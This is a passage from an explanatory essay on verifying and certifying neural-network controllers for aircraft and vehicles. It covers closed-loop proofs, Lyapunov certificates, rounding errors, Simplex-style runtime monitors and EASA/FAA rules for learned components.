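Whether it does come earlier depends on the whole encounter. The network's advice changes the drone's heading, which changes the network's next inputs and therefore its next advice. Engineers call this a closed loop. Katz and colleagues analysed the networks alone and left to future work whether following the advice avoids collisions.

One way to analyse the loop is to start with a box that contains every possible starting state, compute a box that contains every state one step later, and repeat. Each box is somewhat too large, and the next is computed from it, so the error compounds. If every step made the box 5% wider than necessary, after 100 steps it would be about 130 times too wide. It would probably include collisions that cannot happen, so the proof would fail even if the system were safe.

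Christensen and colleagues report that earlier work proved closed-loop avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The full specifications of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu cover up to 10,000 times as many states as the two simplified tables. Christensen and colleagues also cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which concluded that no existing tool could both settle every question and handle large problems. They prefer Safety Nets, which store the correct advice for inputs where the network may be wrong. This is a form of containment, which the next section describes.

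A closed-loop proof also needs assumptions about how quickly the drone responds, how wrong its sensors can be and what the other pilot might do. And it assumes that the network runs on time with its weights intact, which a partitioning kernel can help ensure.

### Certificates of stability and safety

For some controllers there is a way to avoid following the system step by step. Suppose a network has to keep a drone hovering at one spot. A Lyapunov function, V, gives every state x a number that works rather like stored energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the network chooses the action π(x), and the drone's dynamics f then give the next state, the condition to prove is

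V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x except the target

If V falls at every step, the drone settles at the target.

In a very simple case, x is the drone's distance from the target along a line, negative on one side. A network with two ReLUs orders the correction

π(x) = −½ ReLU(x) + ½ ReLU(−x)

which equals −x/2. If the drone carries out the correction exactly, each step halves the distance. With V(x) = x², each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value, so the condition holds.

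People can rarely find V by hand for realistic controllers, so researchers train a second neural network to act as V and use a verifier to check the condition. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the dynamics and V into one large function, so that alpha-beta-CROWN can test whether V falls throughout a region. The proof no longer covers a drone that flies out of this region. A good choice of region is the set of states where V is below some level, because a falling V cannot rise above that level. The drop in V shrinks to zero at the target, so the simple version of the test allows a small tolerance.

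A barrier function serves a similar purpose for safety. It marks a boundary between the system's possible starting states and the unsafe states, and the verifier checks that no step crosses that boundary.

VNN-COMP 2026 indicates how large a system verification tools can handle. One set of 80 questions concerned the stability of a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables and only 275 network parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while the next best tool settled nine. But the questions used a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion instead of the equations themselves. The proofs therefore cover only the imitation, and someone would still have to show that the real drone behaves closely enough to it.

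A second set, cersyve, tested safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The property has to hold for every state within the system's limits, not just near a few examples. Three tools settled all 12 questions, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) work with the exact equations of motion. They argue that alpha-beta-CROWN's approach often takes too much computation on complex systems with more variables, because it bounds V and the dynamics together and the combined bounds quickly become loose. Their tool first divides the space into regions where V, a ReLU network, is linear. Within each region, V is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. Branch and bound then checks that V decreases, which is easier because only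 the dynamics are still nonlinear.

In a two-variable example from Yarbrough and colleagues, a V with eight ReLUs divides the space into 16 regions, and the tool finds violations in ten. It returns these as training examples, and the cycle repeats until no violations remain. They report that the tool lists the regions more than 150 times faster than its competitors and proves the stability of some systems that other leading verifiers cannot handle. They also proved that checking such a V is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as showing that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution.

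The number of state variables is probably the tightest limit on all this work. Describing a rigid aircraft's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation takes 12 variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten would produce a million boxes with six variables and a trillion with 12. Branch and bound skips most of them, but success with six variables is weak evidence that a tool can handle 12.

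### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat weights and inputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. The order of operations therefore matters:

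(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Well-behaved networks rarely produce such extreme sums, but smaller errors of the same kind occur throughout. Two computers can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs because they add the numbers in different orders. If a proof shows that an output stays below 2.5 and its true maximum is 2.4999999, the output on a particular chip could still exceed 2.5.

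The verifier usually computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic too, so it has the same problem. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues instead measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded one in a million. This made the results more believable, but they acknowledged that it did not guarantee them.

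Rounding has even made the competition hard to judge. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the range, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that for such borderline cases the rule cannot provide "an implementation-independent notion of validity".

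The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If an engineer can show that rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, then a real-number proof that the output stays below 2.499 also shows that it stays below 2.5 on the actual computer. The rounding bound must hold for the flight computer's order of operations and number format, so the maker would have to fix both. The verifier's own bounds must also be sound. The developers of PyRAT, which finished third in the competition, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors.

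Independent checking is a stronger remedy for errors in the verifier. Katz and colleagues suggested repeating the important steps in exact arithmetic, or producing a proof that a separate program can check. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) bound each unit with curves instead of straight lines, which can give tighter results. They note that automatic solvers that account for rounding, or machine-checked proofs in Rocq, could confirm that the curves are valid.

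Neither remedy covers every step between the network and the aircraft. The competition's tools analyse a network stored in ONNX, a standard exchange format. A compiler or software library then turns that file into instructions for a particular chip, and an error at this stage could change the network's behaviour after the proof is complete. For seL4, the binary check covers this step on some processors. The same assurance for a neural network would require a similar check on the code that runs it.

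## The view that a verified monitor can make an unverified controller safe

O'Dowd would keep neural networks out of critical control, and verification researchers would allow them only after proving them correct. Engineers who favor a third approach, runtime assurance, would let an unproved network control the aircraft if a trusted program can take over before the network does any harm. That program can be small enough to verify by the methods already described, however large the network is.

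### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the idea in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and his best-known account of it is *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). He designed it for engineers upgrading control software on running equipment, not for neural networks. The new software usually performed better than the old but was much less tested, so Sha proposed keeping simpler, well-understood software running alongside it. One of his examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight control program and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

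A Simplex system has four parts:

- The **untrusted controller** proposes a command at each step. Here it is a neural network.
- The **backup** is a simple controller that engineers have verified.
- The **monitor** decides whether the network's command is acceptable.
- The **switch** passes either the network's command or the backup's to the motors, brakes or control surfaces.

The backup doesn't have to do the network's job. If the network flies a fuel-saving descent, the backup might only level the wings and climb.

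### The invariant

A monitor that waits for something unsafe to happen will act too late. A car one metre from a wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe.

Let R be the set of states that the monitor permits. Engineers have to prove three things:

1. Every state in R is safe.
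2. If the system is in R and the backup is in control, the system stays in R.
3. The monitor passes on the network's command only if every state that could result before the next decision is also in R.

If the three conditions hold, a system that starts in R never leaves it, so the backup can still keep the system safe from every permitted state. None of the conditions involves the network's weights, and the proof holds even if the network gives the worst possible commands.

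An engineer can find R using the Lyapunov functions described in the previous section. The engineer finds a function V for the backup and takes R to be the states where V is below some level, set low enough that R stays within the safety limits. This is much easier for a simple backup than for a neural network, because standard methods can compute V for many simple controllers.

### Stopping for an obstacle

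A neural network is driving a vehicle at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the vehicle stops. The monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and between decisions the network may accelerate the vehicle at up to 2 m/s². R is the set of distance and speed pairs from which braking stops the vehicle in time.

The monitor must switch to the backup when the obstacle is about 42.8 m away, although stopping from 20 m/s takes only 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. The extra distance is needed because once the monitor lets the network continue, it cannot intervene for another 0.1 seconds. In the worst case the network accelerates the vehicle throughout that time, so the vehicle covers 2.0 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.8 m to stop.

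In general, for speed v, time between decisions T, acceleration a and braking b, the switching distance is

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 43 m the monitor can let the network continue, because even in the worst case the vehicle will stop with about 0.2 m to spare. At 42 m the monitor has to brake at once, because if it waited for one more decision, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at nearly 3 m/s.

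The result depends heavily on what the engineers assume about the sensors and the road:

| Assumption | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Exact sensor, braking at 5 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| Sensor may overstate the distance by 5 m | 47.8 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| Both | 58.0 m |
| Sensor misses the obstacle | no guarantee |

On the wet road, a monitor set to 42.8 m could let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, although every step of its proof was correct. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to compare with the limit.

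### Protecting the monitor

The proof also assumes that the monitor's code and data stay intact, that the monitor runs on time, and that no command reaches the brakes or throttle except through the switch. On an ordinary computer, a bug in the network's software could break any of these assumptions, but a partitioned operating system supports all three.

The memory tables keep the network's software from writing to the monitor. Fixed processor windows, as in ARINC 653, keep that software from using up the monitor's processor time. A monitor that missed one decision would need a switching distance of 45.7 m instead of 42.8 m. On seL4, the switch can hold the only capabilities for the brakes and throttle. The network's partition then holds only a capability to send proposals to the switch, so the network cannot operate the brakes or throttle directly.

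Partitioning also reduces the development work. The monitor, switch and backup need Level A development if a failure would be catastrophic, but the network's partition may qualify for a lower level, and its developers can retrain the network without repeating the work on the other parts. The seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts describe a related project at the engineering company ABB, which is evaluating seL4 for protection and control equipment in energy and transport. ABB wants to update less critical software without disturbing the assumptions behind certified functions on the same hardware.

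Kry10's safety manual, described in the same abstracts, applies the approach to industrial machines. Developers first build the function that runs the machine, then a second that stops it if a person comes too close. They then protect the second function from hazards such as corrupted memory and faulty inputs. HAMR, a set of tools whose development is led by Kansas State University, can generate monitors for seL4 systems from the "contracts" that engineers write for each component. Engineers can use the same contract for proofs, tests and checks during operation.

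Large networks usually run on graphics processors or other accelerators, which often write straight to memory, but seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly. A kernel also can't protect against a processor failure that disables the network, monitor and backup together. Because no single failure in an aircraft is allowed to cause a catastrophe, a critical function would need a backup on separate hardware.

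ASTM International published an aviation standard for this design, F3269, in 2017. It first covered uncrewed aircraft, and in 2021 ASTM extended it to aircraft in general under the name run-time assurance. The standard describes how a trusted monitor and recovery functions can bound a "complex function" that developers cannot fully verify by conventional means. It gives applicants and regulators a common template, but the applicant still has to prove the invariant for the particular aircraft.

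### Monitors that have flown

The system with the best flight record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides human pilots. Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground when they are overloaded or black out during hard manoeuvres. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Auto GCAS continually compares the path of an emergency pull-up with a stored map of the terrain. When the pull-up would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. The pull-up serves the same purpose as braking does for the vehicle.

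Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. An older count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. Both organizations developed Auto GCAS with NASA, so these are the developers' own figures, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

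Other buyers have been convinced. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that two more types of aircraft will get it. According to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

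A monitor for a neural network might have to intervene more often than Auto GCAS, which pilots seldom need. Suppose a monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If a pilot needs it once in 10,000 flight hours, the aircraft will crash on average once in 10 million hours. If a badly trained network needs it once an hour, the aircraft will crash on average once in 1,000 hours. A proof of the invariant covers every intervention, however frequent, but it doesn't cover sensor and hardware failures, and a bad controller exposes the aircraft to those far more often.

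Learned controllers have flown behind monitors too, on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test new control software. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team went from installing AI programs to flying them in dogfights against crewed F-16s in less than a year, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that such mock dogfights are now routine.

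James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, says in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that the X-62A can fly very immature software that may perform poorly. He says the aircraft and crew are "never really at risk" because of the system's limits. But the crew were also there to act as safety monitors. The flights show that automatic limits and human supervision together let engineers try out learned controllers quickly, but not how the limits would have performed with nobody on board.

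### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is dividing the software in a similar way for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes include General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), "flight autonomy" software handles basic operations such as taking off, following a path and landing. Separate "mission autonomy" software determines how to carry out a human pilot's orders, including how to respond to unexpected conditions.

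In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, acquisition chief for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, describes flight autonomy as the parts closely tied to flight-critical and safety-critical software. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, fixes the interface between flight autonomy and the AI pilot. Developers can update the AI pilot independently of the safety-critical flight software, according to the standard's project page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. The aircraft makers remain responsible for integrating both, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

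The separation works in flight. In February 2026, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. On 24 February, a YFQ-44A switched in flight from Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, to Anduril's (*Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation on 26 October (Comoglio 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*), and they also carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range (Stassis 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

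An interface that lets companies exchange mission software is not a monitor, though. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the division of work but mentions no monitor that overrides dangerous orders from the mission software. The YFQ-42A has layers of envelope protection, which limit commands so that a manoeuvre cannot overstress the aircraft, but keeping it away from the ground and other aircraft takes further checks.

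The programme's first reported crash started in the autopilot, the part that is supposed to be dependable. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff and was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026), the company's president, David Alexander, says the autopilot was a new design for hard manoeuvring and had made only about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the company's standard one.

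The new autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements for a given manoeuvre, so wrong weight and balance figures lead directly to wrong commands. The error resembles assuming a dry road in the braking example, and it occurred in the same software that enforces the envelope limits. Runtime assurance lowers the demands on the mission software by relying more on the flight software, and it offers no protection if the flight software is wrong.

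### Correcting the network in advance

Safety Nets, a method that Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center study for collision avoidance, does the checking in the laboratory instead of in flight. It is unrelated to the "safety net" in the multicore guidance. The method requires a complete table of correct advice, like the oversized one behind ACAS Xu.

Engineers train a network to imitate the table, run it on every entry, and save the correct advice for the entries it gets wrong. In flight, the software checks whether the current situation is among these exceptions. If it is, the software gives the stored advice, and otherwise it gives the network's. If the table has a million entries and the network gets 97% of them right, the aircraft carries the network and 30,000 exceptions. A better network shortens the list, but the software gives correct advice even with a poor one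 if the list includes every entry the network gets wrong.

Christensen and colleagues tried networks of many shapes on the two simplified systems, HCAS and VCAS. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units and matched at least 97% of the table. The HCAS table took up almost a thousand times as much space as the network and its exceptions combined, and the VCAS table more than ten times as much.

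The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, but real encounters nearly always fall between entries. If the table covers distances of 1,000 and 1,100 feet, checking both doesn't establish what the network will advise at 1,050. An earlier version of Safety Nets covered the space between entries by dividing the situations into 304,000 boxes and using verification tools to check the network throughout each box. It did this for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach. Designers could instead round each measurement to the nearest entry, but the system would then act on a slightly wrong position.

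"Correct" here means that the system agrees with the table, so the system will reproduce any mistake in the table on the aircraft. The method also can't extend to a network that reads camera images, because nobody can list every possible image with its right answer.

### Checking a certificate in flight

Verifying certificates such as barrier functions over the whole range of states before flight can take too much computation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking only the states that the system is about to reach. With 100 grid points per variable, checking every combination of six variables takes a trillion points, while checking along the system's path takes about 100.

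At regular intervals, the monitor observes the system and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach in the near future. A verifier then checks that the barrier conditions hold throughout that region. If they might not hold, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe. The monitor doesn't need access to the network that controls the system.

Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time that the fail-safe needs. The monitor has to look ahead by

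2ε + h

One ε covers the time the verifier takes, during which the system keeps moving. The second covers the wait for the next result. In the braking example, stopping takes 4 seconds and ε is 0.1 seconds, so the monitor would have to predict 4.2 seconds ahead. If its only information about the network is the acceleration limit, the region extends about 100 m down the road, and the monitor could issue a warning long before the vehicle had to brake. A better prediction of the network's behavior would shrink the region.

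Henzinger and colleagues proved that the monitor never gives a false all-clear, provided that the predicted region contains the future states, the verifier is correct, and each check finishes within ε. Ensuring that the region contains the future states requires a trustworthy model of how the system moves. A fixed processor window can help each check finish on time. In a case study of a satellite approaching another spacecraft, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. But a warning is useful only if the fail-safe works from that point, so someone still has to prove the invariant for the fail-safe.

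### The main objections

The monitor needs trustworthy information about its surroundings, which is hardest to provide where learned components are most useful. Auto GCAS can rely on a stored map because mountains don't move, but a car's monitor has to detect pedestrians and deer. If it uses a neural network for this, the trusted computing base again includes an unverified component. A radar or laser sensor that reacts to any solid object is a simpler, independent source of information, but it may also react to harmless objects. A later section discusses whether anyone can specify what a perception component should detect.

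Some tasks have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. It can abandon a landing and climb away, but only while it has fuel. The second condition of the proof requires the backup to keep the system safe indefinitely. For an aircraft, engineers have to replace "indefinitely" with "until it lands", so R must account for fuel, weather and the distance to a runway. As R's description grows, the backup becomes less like the simple program that made the approach attractive.

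A more cautious monitor also reduces performance. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example is following a car, both at 20 m/s. If the monitor has to allow for the car stopping instantly in a crash, the gap must be at least 42.8 m, and other drivers will keep moving into it. If the monitor may assume that the car brakes no harder than 5 m/s², the car covers 40 m before it stops and a gap of 2.8 m is enough. For braking at up to 8 m/s², the gap is 17.8 m. A proof can support any of these distances, but engineers have to decide which assumption is reasonable. The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same choice, since a system that interrupts too often gives pilots a reason to turn it off. According to Air Combat Command, the designers' rule was that the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision.

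Repeated switching can itself be hazardous. Suppose the monitor brakes just inside 42.8 m. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle has slowed to 19.5 m/s and the required distance has shrunk slightly more than the vehicle has advanced, so the monitor returns control to the network. The network accelerates, and 0.1 seconds later the monitor brakes again. The acceleration has gone from −5 to +2 and back to −5 m/s² in a fifth of a second. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the vehicle has a large margin, which reduces performance further.

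Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller would stabilize it alone. For example, suppose a system has two numbers, p and q, that should both be zero. Controller A sets p to 2q and q to 0. Controller B sets q to 2p and p to 0. Either one alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with A from p = 0 and q = 1, the nonzero number doubles at every step.

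A monitor that enforces the invariant would stop this. If B is the backup and R limits p to 2 and q to 4 in absolute value, the monitor refuses A's second command, which would make p 8. B then brings both numbers to zero. However, the monitor protects only quantities in the model. The braking model contains distance and speed, so its proof doesn't cover overheated brakes, a standing passenger or the driver behind.

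## The view that learned components can be certified through their data and development

A network that finds runways in camera images is hard to verify by proof and hard to monitor. Aviation regulators would instead judge it by how its developers chose the data, trained it and tested it.

This view has a precedent in DO-178C, which relies on evidence of disciplined development instead of a measured failure rate. EASA wants comparable evidence for training. Aviation Today (2021) quotes an early EASA paper that proposed shifting assurance to "the correctness and completeness/representativeness of the data" and to the learning itself. Under this approach, which EASA calls learning assurance, developers have to show, with confidence suited to the risk, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the network will perform as required on new data.

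### A runway detector, step by step

Suppose a company wants approval for a network that locates the four corners of a runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, usually called Concept Paper Issue 02, includes a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean among its worked examples. The steps below follow EASA's process as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. All three work for manufacturers that would benefit from a workable route to approval. The numbers in this example are invented.

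The developers begin by specifying the operational design domain, the exact conditions in which the network should work. Here it might cover daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, paved runways without snow, and distances from 4 km down to 300 m. They also set performance requirements, for example that all four predicted runway corners must lie within 2 pixels of their true positions in 99.5% of images. They record all this in a requirements document, which the aircraft's designers also use to determine when to ignore the network.

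Next the developers work out what data they need to cover those conditions. Four kinds of daylight, three runway surfaces and five distance bands make 60 combinations. The data specification might require at least 1,000 images of each, from at least 100 airports, with the corners marked to within half a pixel.

They then check the images they have collected against the specification. The data are complete if every specified combination has images, and representative if the combinations appear in the same proportions as in service. Testing on a complete but unrepresentative set can underestimate the error rate. Suppose the network fails on 5% of images taken in low sun and on 0.2% of the rest. If low sun makes up 1% of the test images, the measured error rate is about 0.25%. If 10% of real approaches happen in low sun, the error rate in service is 0.68%, nearly three times as high.

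The developers also have to keep the test images independent of the training images. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 3,600 during a two-minute approach, and consecutive images are almost identical. If the developers shuffled all the images and set aside a tenth for testing, the test set would consist largely of near-copies of training images. Setting aside all the images from certain airports avoids this. The developers report these checks in a data verification report, which gives the counts for each combination, the rate of labelling errors, and the airports in each set.

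Training produces the frozen weights and a configuration record, which lists the exact images, settings and software versions used to produce them. If the network later malfunctions, an investigator can use the record to trace that version back to its data. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software and to check its output instead. An applicant who wants credit for the training process has to qualify the tools by showing that they are dependable enough for this use.

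The developers now test the trained network on the airports they set aside. They measure how often the predicted corners are accurate enough, how far the corners move when the image contains noise or glare, and what the network does with a snow-covered runway, which is outside its stated conditions. Proof tools can help by checking all small pixel changes to particular images. The verification report contains these measurements and a bound on generalisation, explained below.

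The last step is to put the network on the flight computer. This often means converting its weights to a more compact number format, which changes its outputs slightly. The developers run the same test images on the flight computer and compare the results. Their implementation report might show that no corner moved by more than 0.3 pixels and that every image took less than 40 ms. If they later change the chip or the software that runs the network, they have to work out which earlier results still hold.

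Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, and calls the result a W-shaped process. Developers still apply DO-178C to the code that runs the network.

EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who use them. Engineers need enough technical detail to investigate a fault. A pilot might need only an outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera image, to compare with the view through the window. The aircraft must also record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

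### Bounds on generalisation

A network can do well on its training images and badly on new ones. EASA therefore asks for a quantified limit on the difference. Learning theory supplies such limits, and one of the simplest is

error in use ≤ error in training + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here B is the number of bits needed to store the weights, n is the number of independent training images, and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. The formula covers all 2ᴮ networks that B bits can describe, so it applies to whichever one training produces.

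Suppose the runway detector has a million weights of 32 bits each, the developers have 100,000 training images, and they accept a 1% chance of being wrong. The square root is then about 10.5, so the error in use is at most 1,050 percentage points above the training error. This bound is true but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point would take about 111 billion images.

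The bound is so loose because it must also hold for networks that merely memorised their training images, and a million weights allow a great many of those. Researchers have found tighter bounds, for instance by using networks that compress well. But even if the developers could compress this network to 100,000 bits, the allowance would still be 59 percentage points.

Test images give a much tighter bound. The developers freeze the network before they test it, so the formula has to cover only one network and the term B ln 2 disappears. With 10,000 independent test images, the allowance is 1.5 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. If the network fails on 0.5% of these images, the developers can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than 2% in use.

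The allowance depends heavily on the images being independent. If the 10,000 images come from 200 approaches, and images from the same approach tend to succeed or fail together, the developers have something closer to 200 independent tests, and the allowance grows to almost 11 points. Both bounds also assume that the images come from the same mix of conditions as the flights, so neither applies if airports start painting their runway markings in a new style.

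A 2% limit might be acceptable for a display that a pilot checks against the view outside, but it is far looser than flight control requires. A later section discusses how much of that gap more testing could close. In practice, applicants combine theory with varied and deliberately difficult tests. EASA also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete methods. According to EASA, the consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

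### Automation and criticality

EASA grades an application separately by its software level, from A to E, and by how much the AI does without a person, from 0 to 3. According to the summary EASA (2026) gave Asia-Pacific regulators in September, Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions. At Level 1 the AI assists people, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement.

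The runway detector could fall almost anywhere on these scales. If it only draws an outline on a display, it is at automation Level 1, and on a clear day a pilot would notice a misplaced outline. If the autopilot follows it while a pilot watches, it is at automation Level 2. If the autopilot relies on it alone to land in poor visibility, a wrong output could destroy the aircraft, so the network would need software Level A.

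EASA says it will not initially accept learned components at software Level A or B. This excludes the most valuable use of a runway detector, landing in poor visibility at airports without radio guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not lower a network's level just because it is a small part of a larger system. A designer who hopes to lower the network's level by adding a monitor would presumably have to justify the lower level in the aircraft's safety assessment.

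EASA warns in its summary that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself either, and that people may trust a system too much or too little.

### The rules in late 2026

No regulator has yet adopted binding, detailed rules for learned components in aircraft. The main documents cover different ground:

| Document | Status | Automation | Software level | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
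| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | published March 2024, not binding | Levels 1 and 2 | not A or B at first | Level 3, reinforcement learning |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | comments closed March 2026 | Levels 1 and 2 | limited at first | Level 3, reinforcement learning, generative AI |
| Joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 | draft | crewed and uncrewed aircraft | C and D | reinforcement learning, security, human factors |
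| FAA roadmap | published 2024, a strategy | no fixed levels | starts low, such as D | networks that keep learning in service |

Reinforcement learning, which appears in three of the rows, trains a network by trial and reward. Most current guidance covers supervised learning, in which developers supply examples with the right answers, as they do for the runway detector.

Issue 02 has some practical effect, although it is not binding. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product.

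EASA's NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, would turn the guidance into formal specifications. It also covers unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no answers attached, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its article *Navigating the Runway*, that safety-related systems must not learn in operation. Developers must retrain them on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change.

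A second proposal will fit these general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. The plan, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend, from aircraft design to air traffic control. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

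In June 2026, EASA released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stored knowledge) (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's unsigned essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft also changes how software levels are assigned. A system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. However, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says in the Halldale article that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035.

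ED-324/ARP6983 is the document most likely to become the equivalent of DO-178C, because European and American regulators both help write it. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE set up its committee in 2019. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. In December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

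The FAA prefers to learn from individual products before writing general rules. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, whose weights are frozen, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. The agency will start with learned AI. For each early product, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence is required in a document called an issue paper.

The FAA also has doubts about ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the network, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For the runway detector, the test and implementation reports would then matter more than the training records.

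In a more recent study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues instead apply the Overarching Properties to an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. These are a short set of general properties proposed as an alternative to long lists of objectives. Broadly, developers must show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. They must support each claim with an explicit argument whose premises a reviewer can challenge.

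British military rules also focus on results. MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, calls for AI performance targets and evidence that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. Where AI replaces an existing method, showing that the AI performs at least as well may be enough.

### Approvals so far

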